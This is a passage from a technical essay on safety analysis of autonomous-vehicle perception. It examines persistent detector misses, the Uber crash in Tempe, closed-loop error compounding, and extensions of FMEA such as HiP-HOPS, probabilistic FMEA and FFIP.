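Both detectors can miss a pedestrian for a few frames without harm, because the tracker drops an object only after five missed frames in a row. The worksheet row "misses a pedestrian" leaves out how long the miss lasts, when it happens and what the car does in the meantime.

### How long the miss lasts

Suppose that in 10 percent of frames neither detector reports a certain pedestrian. If these misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in five consecutive frames is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If each miss instead has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 0.066, which is about 6,600 times as high.

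Both cases have an average error rate of 0.1. In the second, a miss follows another miss with probability 0.9 and follows a detection with probability 1/90, so the average is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1/90 = 0.1.

| | Independent misses | Persistent misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames missed | 10% | 10% |
| Average length of a run of misses | 1.1 frames | 10 frames |
| Chance of missing five given frames in a row | 0.00001 | 0.066 |
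| Chance of missing ten given frames in a row | 0.0000000001 | 0.039 |

A test on separate images gives the same result whether errors are scattered across frames or persist from one frame to the next, so the team needs continuous recordings to tell the difference. Persistent errors are more likely, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. If a pedestrian's dark clothing causes an error in one frame, it is likely to cause another a twentieth of a second later.

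In the last row of the table, the team makes the tracker wait for ten missed frames instead of five before it drops a pedestrian. This makes a wrongly dropped pedestrian 100,000 times less likely if misses are independent, but only about two fifths less likely if they are persistent. The longer wait also makes the car brake more often for people who have already left the road.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of such gaps in a simulator. The researchers ran Baidu's Apollo driving software but replaced its sensors and detectors with a program that supplied the true objects and added chosen errors. In one scenario, the car followed another vehicle to a red light, and the vehicle vanished and reappeared according to a two-state model like the one above. Raising the share of frames in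 which the vehicle was detected helped prevent collisions up to about 75 percent, but made no difference beyond that. The length of the longest gap had a much greater effect. The car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough.

### When the miss comes

Whether a gap does harm also depends on where the car is when it begins. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the road and the planner brakes at the last moment that still allows a stop, to avoid braking needlessly. The longest gap the car can afford is then

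(d − vt − v²/2a) / v,

where d is the distance to the pedestrian when the gap begins, v is the car's speed, t is the total delay of the braking system and a is the deceleration. The table uses the delay of 0.55 seconds from the late-stop example and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Gap begins 60 metres away | Gap begins 24 metres away |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6.1 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
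| 50 km/h | 2.9 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

At 20 frames per second, the average run of persistent misses lasts half a second. This is harmless in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the tracker drops the pedestrian just before the planner would have braked, the detectors find the pedestrian again at 17 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 23 kilometres an hour. The worksheet covers all four cases in one row, with one severity rating and one occurrence rating.

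The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that the planner can respond to the first new report. A tracker that has dropped an object starts again with no record of the object's motion. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports simulations in which the vehicle ahead on a highway went undetected for more than 0.4 seconds. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. The autonomous car crashed in 27.3 percent of runs. In stop-and-go traffic, the same kind of error caused fewer collisions but many near misses.

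An average over the whole approach can hide when perception errors occur. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated crash in which Apollo perceived a pedestrian 45 percent of the time in the last four seconds before impact. It perceived the pedestrian continuously from about half a second before impact, but braked too late.

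### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did in those seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
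| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her tracking history, and with it the evidence that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane. If it had classified her as a bicycle throughout, it would have been wrong in every frame but would have kept that evidence. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

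The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. By the time it ended, the car could not avoid a collision within the system's braking limits. The designers had specified that in this situation the car should sound an alert and slow gradually, but not brake fully to reduce the force of the impact. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it struck the pedestrian.

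The Volvo's emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, since their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The operator, whose job was to intervene, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact.

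Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no relevant mechanical defect. Even so, an FMEA could have included several of these contributions to the crash. "Reports the wrong class" is an obvious failure mode for a classifier, and "intermittent operation" is on the Department of Defense's checklist. To connect these failure modes to the crash, an analyst would have had to know that a change of class erased the tracking history and trace the effect through the path prediction. The analyst could then have listed the lost history in the effect columns.

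A row of an FMEA worksheet can also cover the missing factory braking, under the Department of Defense's rule for backups. Another row can cover the operator, because "does not take over in time" is a reasonable failure mode for a person and the international FMEA standard covers human action.

The one-second pause is harder to catch with FMEA. A row for the planner could list the failure mode "brakes too late", but the pause was a deliberate part of the design, and a real worksheet would more probably have listed it as a control that reduces the risk of needless braking. The requirements also made no provision for people crossing mid-block, so an analyst who looked for failure modes by negating each written function would have had no function to negate.

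Even with all these rows, the worksheet would not have shown how the delays combined. The software used 4.4 of the available 5.6 seconds before it recognised an emergency, and the pause used another second. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to brake fully even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

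Piazzoni and colleagues imitated the crash in another simulation. The software received a perfect detection of a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame, but at random moments it lost track of the pedestrian and treated the next detection as a new object. As the chance of this approached one half, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's velocity, and it did not brake. Frequent short interruptions had been easier to handle than rare long ones when the car was following a vehicle straight ahead, but they were dangerous when someone was about to enter the car's path from the side. No single measure of persistence therefore covers both situations.

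### When an error changes the next input

A braking system works in a closed loop because its outputs change the inputs it later receives. If the car brakes, the next camera image shows the road from a different place than it would have otherwise. An open-loop test replays recorded inputs, so the next frame is the same whatever the planner decides. In a closed-loop test, on a track or in a simulator, the planner's decision affects the next frame. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an open-loop test scores software in the states that an expert driver reached, while a closed-loop test scores it in the states that it brought about itself.

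In the earlier example where hard braking tips the car's nose down, the tracker drops the pedestrian and the planner releases the brakes. The nose then rises, the detectors find the pedestrian again, and the planner brakes again. If the brakes are on only half the time, the car's braking distance at 50 kilometres an hour is about 24 metres instead of 12. Recordings from a car driving steadily would not show this cycle, because its nose stayed level.

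Errors can also compound without any such oscillation. An error moves the vehicle to a place where the next error is more likely, which moves it further. TaxiNet, a neural network, has this weakness. Boeing developed it for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is heading, and a controller steers accordingly. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) sorted the estimates for 11,108 images into five positions.

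| True position | Share of position estimates that are correct |
|---|---|
| Far left | 25% |
| Left | 37% |
| Centre | 84% |
| Right | 66% |
| Far right | 36% |

The network is most accurate when the aircraft is on the centre line, probably because most of its training images came from there. When the aircraft is off the line, nearly all the wrong estimates place it closer to the line than it is. The network put the aircraft on the centre line for 63 percent of the images from the left and 38 percent of those from the far left. If the heading also looks correct, the controller then steers straight ahead, so the system often leaves a drift to the left uncorrected. However, the network almost never mistook left for right.

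To find out how these errors affect the aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities taken from the test results. They combined the table with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's motion, and used a program to calculate the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far. They then added a guard that examines the network's internal activity and rejects suspicious images. The network was more accurate on the roughly 82 percent of images that passed, and this improvement lowered the calculated risk.

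The calculation assumes that each image is drawn independently from the same mix of conditions. The tracker example made the same assumption about misses, and darkness violates it because it lasts from one image to the next. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) repeats the analysis with separate tables for bright and dark images. The network's heading estimates were right for 91 percent of the bright images and 54 percent of the dark ones. The next table gives the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line within 40 time steps, with the lighting fixed for 20 steps at a time.

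| Lighting | Aircraft probably starts on the line, heading straight | Aircraft probably starts near the line |
|---|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 | 0.099 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 | 0.694 |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 0.307 | 0.462 |

In the first column, the network makes about five times as many heading errors in the dark as in the light, but the aircraft is 18 times as likely to stray. Feedback can also reduce the effect of errors. In the light, 9 percent of headings are wrong, so the network would make three or four such errors in 40 steps, yet the aircraft strays in only 3 percent of cases because later correct estimates undo most of the effect.

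The order of the conditions also matters. An aircraft that starts near the line strays with a probability of 0.371 when the light is bright and then dark, but 0.570 when it is dark and then bright, presumably because good light at the start lets it centre itself before errors become more frequent. Both sequences have the same number of steps in each kind of light, so their average accuracy would be the same. An FMEA row for "wrong heading" would have a single occurrence rating for all of these cases. The figures come from a simplified model with a handful of positions and headings, so they show the size of such effects better than the risk to a real aircraft.

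### How well accuracy predicts safe driving

Standard accuracy scores for detectors count a missed car far ahead the same as one just in front. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed weighting each error by its effect on the planner. They trained a network to predict where a car will drive in the next four seconds from the objects around it. They then gave the network a detector's output in place of the true objects and measured how much the prediction changed. A perfect detector scores zero. A phantom vehicle just ahead of the car changes the prediction a lot, while one parked to the side hardly changes it.

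Philion and colleagues picked scenes in which their score and the standard ones disagreed about which errors were worse, and people agreed with their score 79 percent of the time. This is evidence that the score reflects human judgement, but it doesn't show whether the score predicts crashes. The score also depends on the planner, so, as *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out, engineers should compare only scores computed with the same planner. It is still an open-loop measure, because the car never carries out the changed plan.

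Studies from 2025 and 2026 have compared open-loop and closed-loop results directly, though for planners instead of detectors. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for systems tested both ways and calculated rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures rank the systems in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and near 0 if there is no relation.

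| Open-loop measure | Systems compared | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human driver's path | 7 | −0.36 |
| Avoidance of at-fault collisions | 8 | 0.45 |
| Progress along the route | 8 | 0.83 |
| Combined score for safety, progress and comfort | 8 | 0.90 |

Smaller is better for the first measure, so a perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1. UniAD had the smallest distance from the human path but the second-worst driving score of the seven systems. The combined score was a far better predictor, which suggests that the choice of open-loop measure matters a lot.

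The weak result for collisions needs careful interpretation because all eight systems avoided at-fault collisions in at least 97.8 percent of cases, which left little to rank them by. The closed-loop score also penalises slow driving, so it doesn't measure only safety. SafeDrive, the system with the best collision record, came fifth of eight because it was too cautious. Wang and colleagues suggest that small deviations compound. A planner that is slightly slow loses little in a four-second test, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. They present this as a plausible explanation and did not test it.

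Other comparisons also give mixed results. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of its planner and found that better open-loop collision scores went with worse closed-loop driving. The paper suggests this is because recorded vehicles don't react to the car. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the system with the smallest open-loop error was not the best in closed loop, but the system with the largest error was also the worst in closed loop. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which open-loop error was a good predictor of closed-loop failures within one family of designs but not across families.

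If detectors behave like planners in this respect, a higher accuracy score would be reasonable evidence of greater safety when the braking team retrains the same detector for the same planner, but much weaker evidence when the team switches to a detector of a different design.

### Slower loops

A deployed model can also influence the data used to train its successor. The National Academies say that systems in open environments need an "outer loop", in which engineers collect examples of whatever is new and retrain the model on them. If the model helps choose the examples, its blind spots affect what the next version learns.

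Suppose the braking team's cars save an image whenever a detector reports a pedestrian. The cars pass 100,000 pedestrians, of whom 3,000 are in dark clothing at night, and both detectors miss the same 1,000 of those 3,000 and nobody else. The new training set contains 2,000 such people among 99,000, so their share falls from 3 percent to 2. If the next version encounters the same mix of pedestrians and misses half of those in dark clothing at night, their share in the following set will be about 1.5 percent. A test drawn from the saved images would show no misses. If the team used these data to revise the occurrence ratings in its FMEA, the ratings would omit the misses too. Saving some images at random and having people label them would break the feedback loop.

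The people who supervise a system also adapt to it. The Tempe investigation found that, while the car was moving, the operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. A low occurrence rating for "operator does not take over", set when testing began and operators were alert, could become wrong as the system's good performance made them less attentive.

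### Writing time into the worksheet

A defender of FMEA can answer that an analyst can write "late", "intermittent" or "stuck" in the failure mode column. The Department of Defense's checklist already has entries of this kind. On this view, the row "misses a pedestrian" is vague about time because the analyst didn't specify the timing.

More precise rows would recover much of what this one leaves out. The braking team could split it in two.

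| Failure mode | Effect at the next level | Data needed for the occurrence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Neither detector reports a pedestrian for one to four frames | The tracker keeps the pedestrian on the list | Share of frames missed |
| Neither detector reports a pedestrian for five frames or more | The tracker drops the pedestrian | Lengths of runs of misses in unbroken recordings |

The second row would separate independent misses from persistent ones, because its occurrence rating would be far higher for persistent misses. Similarly, a row for "classification alternates" could have led Uber's engineers to ask what the software does with an object's history when its class changes. An analyst can do this without mathematics but needs to know the neighbouring component well.

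"Late" is less useful without a time limit, and the limit depends on the situation. If a half-second gap in detection begins 24 metres from the pedestrian, it is harmless at 30 kilometres an hour but causes a collision at 50. In simulations for *CoPEM* (2022), a delay in detecting a pedestrian led to a collision in some runs but not others. The team can calculate the limit with the formula above if the pedestrian stands still and the car's actions don't affect the length of the gap. Otherwise, it needs a model of how the situation develops. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), for instance, calculates accident probabilities from a model that distinguishes between perception failures in different braking states.

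Feedback is even harder to record in a worksheet row, because the columns run in one direction, from cause to failure mode to effect. In the nose-dive example, correct braking makes the detectors lose the pedestrian, which makes the actuator release the brakes. A team could list "car's nose tips down" as a cause of missed pedestrians, but it would still need a simulation or a test drive to learn whether the brakes release once or keep cycling, and how far the car travels meanwhile. Dynamic versions of FMEA therefore add simulation to the worksheet.

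Methods that start from the whole system need such tests too. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to software that learns by trial and error, and its list of unsafe actions includes delayed and premature ones. The paper proposes finding out which delays are dangerous for a delivery drone by running the trained software with sensor delays of up to five frames.

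## Extensions of FMEA to interfaces, multiple failures and changing conditions

Engineers have been extending FMEA for decades to cover some of these hazards. Some extensions add rows for the links between components or for combinations of failures. Others replace the analyst's reasoning about effects with a calculation or a simulation. All need more information than an ordinary worksheet holds.

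### Interface FMEA

An interface FMEA treats the links between components as items that can fail. The team first draws a boundary diagram, which shows the components, the outside factors that affect them, and the links between them. It then fills in an interface matrix, a grid that records the data, energy, material or physical effects that pass from each component to every other. For each entry, the team lists what the receiving component needs and the ways the link could fail to meet that need, then traces the effects as in any FMEA.

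| From / to | Camera detector | Radar detector | Tracker | Planner | Actuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | – | | Objects and confidence scores | | |
| Radar detector | | – | Objects | | |
| Tracker | | | – | Object list with scores | |
| Planner | | | | – | Brake command |
| Actuator | Tilt of the car | Tilt of the car | | | – |

The last row has entries because braking tips the car's nose down. A team that recorded only data would leave them out and miss the hazard that hard braking makes the detectors lose the pedestrian.

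The tracker only passes on the camera detector's confidence scores, so the planner depends on the detector even though the two have no direct link. A team that checked each link separately might find nothing wrong with either. The item in this row is therefore the whole path from detector to planner.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Confidence score, from the camera detector through the tracker to the planner |
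| Function | Keep to the scale used to tune the planner, on which 70 percent of reports scored 0.8 are correct |
| Failure mode | The scale changes |
| Local effect | A pedestrian at dusk scores 0.75 instead of 0.85 |
| Effect at the next level | The score is below the planner's threshold of 0.8 |
| End effect | The car does not brake and hits the pedestrian |
| Cause | The team replaced the detector and kept the old threshold |
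| Detection control | Joint tests of the new detector and the planner on pedestrians who score near the threshold |
| Severity | 10 |

An ordinary FMEA can include interface problems too. Sulaman and colleagues listed interface errors among the causes of component failures in their collision avoidance system. But the changed scale needs its own row, because the detector and the planner both meet their own specifications.

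For the 18 models in Apollo, the matrix would have 306 cells, and at ten minutes each the team would need a little over a week to fill it in. Wording the function is harder. If the team writes "deliver a score between 0 and 1", the new detector meets that description and the row disappears. The matrix also doesn't prompt the team to consider pedestrians whom both detectors miss, or the overturned lorry that each leaves to the other, because nothing passes between the two detectors.

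### Simulating the likeliest combinations

Computers can work through many more failures than a team can. Price's *AutoSteve* describes a program that Ford adopted internationally to analyse car wiring. The program simulates the intact circuit while switches and sensor inputs change, and records which functions, such as "low beam" or "doors locked", are active at each step. It then repeats the simulation with a failed component and writes any difference into a worksheet row. In one airbag circuit, a horn relay that sticks open also disables the front airbags.

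The simulation is qualitative and treats each resistance as zero, an ordinary load or infinite, so engineers can run it before they have chosen exact parts. It cut the work on a complex system from several months to less than a day, although the program took about 21 person-years to research and develop.

Simulation can improve an FMEA even when only one thing fails. In one simulation, a headlamp cluster lost its connection to ground, and eight lamps lit up instead of two. The engineer at first suspected a mistake in the model, but the current was running backwards through otherwise unpowered fuses and switches, a path few people would trace on paper.

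Price and Taylor (2002), in *Automated multiple failure FMEA*, point out that engineers could not read and act on a report covering every combination of failures, even if a computer wrote it. Their program therefore uses approximate failure rates to choose the most likely combinations, simulates only those, and picks out the important results. They found that this worked well on a range of realistically complex electrical subsystems.

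The same selection could mislead the braking team, because multiplying the two detectors' separate miss rates could make a joint miss look too rare to simulate. The team could correct this by entering a measured joint rate, but it would then already know that the detectors share errors.

### Deriving the table from fault trees

HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies) selects combinations of failures by their effect instead of their likelihood. Walker, Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the method in *Semi-Automatic FMEA supporting complex systems with combinations and sequences of failures* (2009). Engineers start with a diagram of the system and annotate each component with logical expressions. These state which internal failures and faulty inputs could cause the component's output to be missing, appear when it should not, come at the wrong time or have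 the wrong value.

The program then starts from a failure of the whole system and follows the connections backwards to everything that could cause it. This produces a set of fault trees, which the program reduces to minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures sufficient to cause the system failure. It then sorts the cut sets by component and prints them as an FMEA table with an extra column for further failures. *A Method and Tool Support for Model-based Semi-automated Failure Modes* (Papadopoulos, Parker and Grante, 2004) demonstrated an earlier version on a prototype steering system with no mechanical link to the wheels.

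For a pedestrian in the car's path, the braking team's annotations could be:

no brake pressure = actuator fault OR no brake command

no brake command = planner fault OR pedestrian not on the list

pedestrian not on the list = tracker fault OR (camera detector misses AND radar detector misses)

Here a "miss" means one that lasts at least five frames. The program would combine the three lines into this table.

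| Failure | Further failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator fault | None | Car does not brake |
| Planner fault | None | Car does not brake |
| Tracker fault | None | Car does not brake |
| Camera detector misses | Radar detector misses | Car does not brake |
| Radar detector misses | Camera detector misses | Car does not brake |

The last two rows matter most for the argument against FMEA. The engineer who annotated the tracker only had to know that it keeps a pedestrian on the list as long as one detector reports the person. Nobody had to suspect that the detectors share a blind spot, so HiP-HOPS can produce a row for a dangerous combination that nobody had thought of.

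Working backwards also saves effort, because the program never examines combinations that do no harm. Walker and colleagues calculate that checking pairs of failures one by one would take about half a million checks in a system with 1,000 possible failures. They say that, once engineers have written the annotations, their tool typically needs only seconds for a system of hundreds of components. The published examples are smaller. Walker and colleagues analyse the two left wheels of a simplified electronic braking system, and *Engineering failure analysis and design optimisation with HiP-HOPS* (2010) uses a simplified fuel system for a ship's engine.

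The braking example also shows how HiP-HOPS handles some shared causes. Two control units had to agree before the system sent a brake command, but both relied on the same wheel sensor. The program correctly listed a sensor that reads too high as enough to cause a wrong command by itself.

The program found this shared cause because it was in the wiring. What learned detectors share may be in their training data, which no wiring diagram shows. Suppose the team knows that neither detector has learned to recognise people pushing carts. It can add this to both annotations:

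(camera error OR cart) AND (radar error OR cart) = cart OR (camera error AND radar error).

A person pushing a cart now counts as a sufficient cause, with its own row in the table. But if the team doesn't know about the carts, the table will show only the pair of misses, and a calculation from separate error rates will greatly underestimate how often that pair occurs. Walker and colleagues limit their probability calculations to hardware.

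Fault trees can also change the ranking of rows in a conventional table. *An integrated FTA FMEA model for risk analysis of engineering systems* (Shafiee et al., 2019) weights each risk priority number by the component's importance to the system, and applies this to a blowout preventer on an undersea well. Importance here is Birnbaum's measure, the increase in the probability of system failure when the component fails. For the brake actuator this is close to 1. For the camera detector it is the chance that the radar detector misses the same person, which is 0.01 if the errors are independent but 0.31 if their correlation is 0.3. The weighting is sensible, but for the two detectors it depends on this correlation, which is the figure the team is least likely to have.

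### The order of failures

Some combinations of failures are dangerous only in a particular order. A system stops if the switch that activates its backup fails before the main component does, but keeps running if the switch fails afterwards, because the backup is already on. Walker and colleagues added a logic called Pandora to HiP-HOPS, with operators for one event coming before another and for two events happening at once. In their braking example, the effect of two wheels locking depends on the order in which they lock.

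| How the left wheels lock | Effect | Criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Front, then rear | The car may veer into oncoming traffic | Relatively critical |
| Both at once | A sudden pull to one side surprises the driver | Very critical |
| Rear, then front | The car is less stable, but one rear wheel still grips | Limited |

Pandora records the order of events but not the time between them. To distinguish a gap of four frames from a gap of five, the braking team would have to define "missed for five frames" as a single event, as in the annotations above. The team would still have to measure how often such gaps occur.

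### Probabilistic FMEA

Grunske, Colvin and Winter (2007), in *Probabilistic model-checking support for FMEA*, proposed a method that includes time and probability. Engineers model the system as a set of states, with probabilities or rates of moving between them. They write the hazard as a formula, such as "the airbag fires within ten hours although there has been no crash", and set a tolerable limit. Then they add a failure mode to the model. A program called a model checker calculates the hazard's probability from the states the system can reach, and the engineers compare the result with the limit.

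*Safety Analysis of an Airbag System using Probabilistic FMEA*, by Aljazzar, Fischer and colleagues, applies probabilistic FMEA to an industrial airbag design from the supplier TRW. It covers ten failure modes and compares versions of the system with one and two microcontrollers. The limit for the airbag firing without a crash was one in 100 million per hour of driving, which the version with one microcontroller exceeded in some cases. The version with two stayed within the limit.

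The model checker also helped the team decide what to repair. The most likely paths to an unwanted firing of the airbag went through the microcontroller, although the least reliable component was the firing circuit. A team that ranked parts by failure rate would have started with that circuit.

The largest model had 615,600 states. Calculating whether the airbag would fire in time after a crash took about five minutes, but calculating the risk of an unwanted firing during a ten-hour drive took more than twelve hours. To keep the model this small, the researchers reduced 1,024 possible sensor values to four categories, but a camera image has millions of values and no obvious categories.

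For the braking system, this approach could supply a figure that an ordinary worksheet lacks. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for two seconds, or 40 frames, and both detectors miss the person in 10 percent of frames. The model needs only six states, one for "detected" and one for each consecutive miss up to the fifth.

| Pattern of misses | Chance that the tracker drops the pedestrian within two seconds |
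|---|---|
| Independent from frame to frame | 0.03% |
| Each miss followed by another with probability 0.9 | 27% |

The team can base its occurrence rating on these results instead of the share of frames missed, but the results are only as reliable as the assumed pattern. Păsăreanu, Watson and their colleagues used the same kind of calculation to analyze the taxiing network, with a table of test results representing the learned component. Their analyses come close to a probabilistic FMEA of such a component, although they did not produce a worksheet. The calculated risk depended heavily on the assumed duration of darkness.

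Aljazzar and colleagues also found that simultaneous failures of several components contributed little to the risk, and concluded that such cases can be left out when they are this unlikely. This supports the single-failure rule for the airbag's hardware, but not for two detectors that tend to miss the same pedestrians.

### Injecting faults into a simulated car

A more detailed simulation can include the car's motion, which a model with a few hundred thousand states has to simplify. In *Automatic Model-Based Reliability Analysis*, Miller, Sewell and Dominguez-Garcia (2006) generated FMEAs from simulations of a whole vehicle or subsystem, using an electronic steering system as their example. According to *Efficient exploration of safety relevant systems*, ISO 26262 prescribes fault injection, the deliberate insertion of faults, when the required safety level is particularly high.

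The braking team would simulate an approach to a pedestrian without faults, then repeat it with a fault and compare the two. Suppose the car is braking from 50 kilometres an hour at 8 metres per second squared when the pedestrian drops off the object list for half a second. The car coasts for that half second, so its stopping distance increases by its speed at that point multiplied by half a second.

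| Time spent braking before the fault | Speed when the fault begins | Extra stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 km/h | 6.9 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | 36 km/h | 4.9 metres |
| 1 second | 21 km/h | 2.9 metres |

A pocket calculator is enough to work out these figures. A simulator is needed when the fault changes what the sensors receive next, for example by tilting the car.

With 30 failure modes, 20 starting distances, 5 durations, 10 speeds and 4 kinds of lighting, the team needs 120,000 runs. At a minute per run, 100 computers would finish in 20 hours. Injecting every pair of failure modes at the same moment would take them another 12 days. This is feasible, unlike filling in that many rows by hand, but the runs still cover only one simulated road and one pedestrian.

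Automation also makes it practical to repeat the analysis after a design change. In *A layered approach to automated electrical safety analysis in automotive environments*, Price, Snooke and Lewis (2006) separated their wiring model into layers for functions, components and electrical behaviour. Engineers can replace the bottom layer with a more exact simulator as the design develops, keep the other layers, and see how each change affects the FMEA. The braking team could use a similar arrangement to rerun the planner's rows whenever it replaces a detector. This would have exposed the outdated threshold if the simulation had used the new detector's real scores and included pedestrians at dusk.

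### Monitoring and system response

The detection rating in an ordinary FMEA covers tests done before the product reaches customers. The 2019 AIAG and VDA handbook added a supplement, FMEA for monitoring and system response (FMEA-MSR), for failures during customer use. The team estimates how often a cause will arise during use, describes how the car or its driver would detect the problem, and checks whether the response comes soon enough. It then rates the effect that remains after the response. Frequency and monitoring ratings replace the occurrence and detection ratings.

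Two causes of the same failure mode show how much the result depends on monitoring.

| Column | Dirty lens | Unfamiliar clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Mud covers part of the camera lens | The training images included too few people in dark clothing |
| Failure mode | Camera detector misses a pedestrian | Camera detector misses a pedestrian |
| Monitoring | A check of image sharpness finds the mud within a second | None, because the image is sharp |
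| Response | The car warns the driver and slows down | None |
| Remaining effect if radar also misses | The driver has time to brake | The car hits the pedestrian |
| Monitoring rating | 2 | 10 |

The supplement suits components that give some sign when they fail. A network that misses a pedestrian usually gives none, since its output is the same as for an empty road. The team could monitor the camera detector by comparing it with the radar detector, but this would not reveal cases in which both miss the pedestrian, when intervention is most needed.

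Checking the response against the time available is still useful. An engineer filling in such a row for Uber's test car would have had to write the one-second delay before braking next to the time left before a collision.

### Functional Failure Identification and Propagation

Functional Failure Identification and Propagation (FFIP) is a related method for the early stages of design. Shefa and Topcu (2025) list its four steps in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*. First, engineers link each function of the system to the components that carry it out and map the flows of energy, material and signals between them. Second, they define each component's normal and failed states and describe how it behaves in each. Third, they write rules for deciding whether a function is healthy, degraded, lost, or without any flow to act on. Finally, they simulate faults and record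 what happens to every function.

A simulation of the braking system might produce this record for a pedestrian in the road.

| Event | Detect objects | Track objects | Command braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy |
| Mud covers the camera lens | Degraded | Healthy | Healthy |
| The radar detector also misses the pedestrian for five frames | Lost | No flow | No flow |

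The last line distinguishes the function that was lost from those that had no input, so an engineer would know to check the detectors rather than the planner.

Researchers have also extended FFIP to effects that travel along paths the designers did not intend. In Shefa and Topcu's example, a power grid has separate regions, and when one substation shuts down, its load shifts to neighbouring substations, which then overload and fail. The car's tilt under braking is also an unintended path.

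Shefa and Topcu compared FFIP with FMEA and with functional hazard analysis, which lists a system's functions and assesses the harm that would result if each one malfunctioned. They credit FFIP with identifying emergent behaviour, tracing how faults spread, and handling multiple failures. The other two methods rate likelihood and severity, which basic FFIP does not. A team using FFIP would therefore need another way to decide which findings to address first.

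This comparison is based on a review of published work, not on trials of the methods, and it considers FMEA in its ordinary form. HiP-HOPS produces an FMEA table that covers multiple failures, so the advantage on that criterion comes from having a system model, not from FFIP in particular. Shefa and Topcu describe FFIP as less subjective because a simulation works out the effects, but someone still chooses the states, flows and rules. If the team models the camera detector as either working or blinded, no simulation will show it missing a person in dark clothing when the lens is clean.

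### Whether these methods are still FMEA

AutoSteve, probabilistic FMEA, fault injection and FFIP are still inductive, since each starts with a failure and finds its effect. HiP-HOPS is deductive: its output looks like an FMEA worksheet, but the program derives every row by working backward from the system failure. Conversely, Price notes that the results of simulating multiple failures could supply the contents of a fault tree. Once a team has a good model of the system, the direction of reasoning mostly affects how much computing the analysis needs.

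The success of these methods counts against the part of Leveson's critique that attributes FMEA's weakness to dividing the system into parts. Engineers who use HiP-HOPS still describe each component separately, but in more detail, often with annotations they can reuse in other systems. The program then derives the dangerous combinations from those descriptions. Decomposition therefore works for combinations of known failures, as long as the analysis includes a step that combines the component descriptions.

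Critics can rightly reply that the extra information is about the whole system. An ordinary worksheet does not contain the connections between components, the list of system failures or the behaviour of the surroundings. Güdemann and Ortmeier (2010), in *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis*, attribute the greater precision of model-based methods to their analysis of the whole system, including its environment. Citing HiP-HOPS or a simulator as proof that FMEA can handle interactions therefore means accepting that the worksheet alone cannot.

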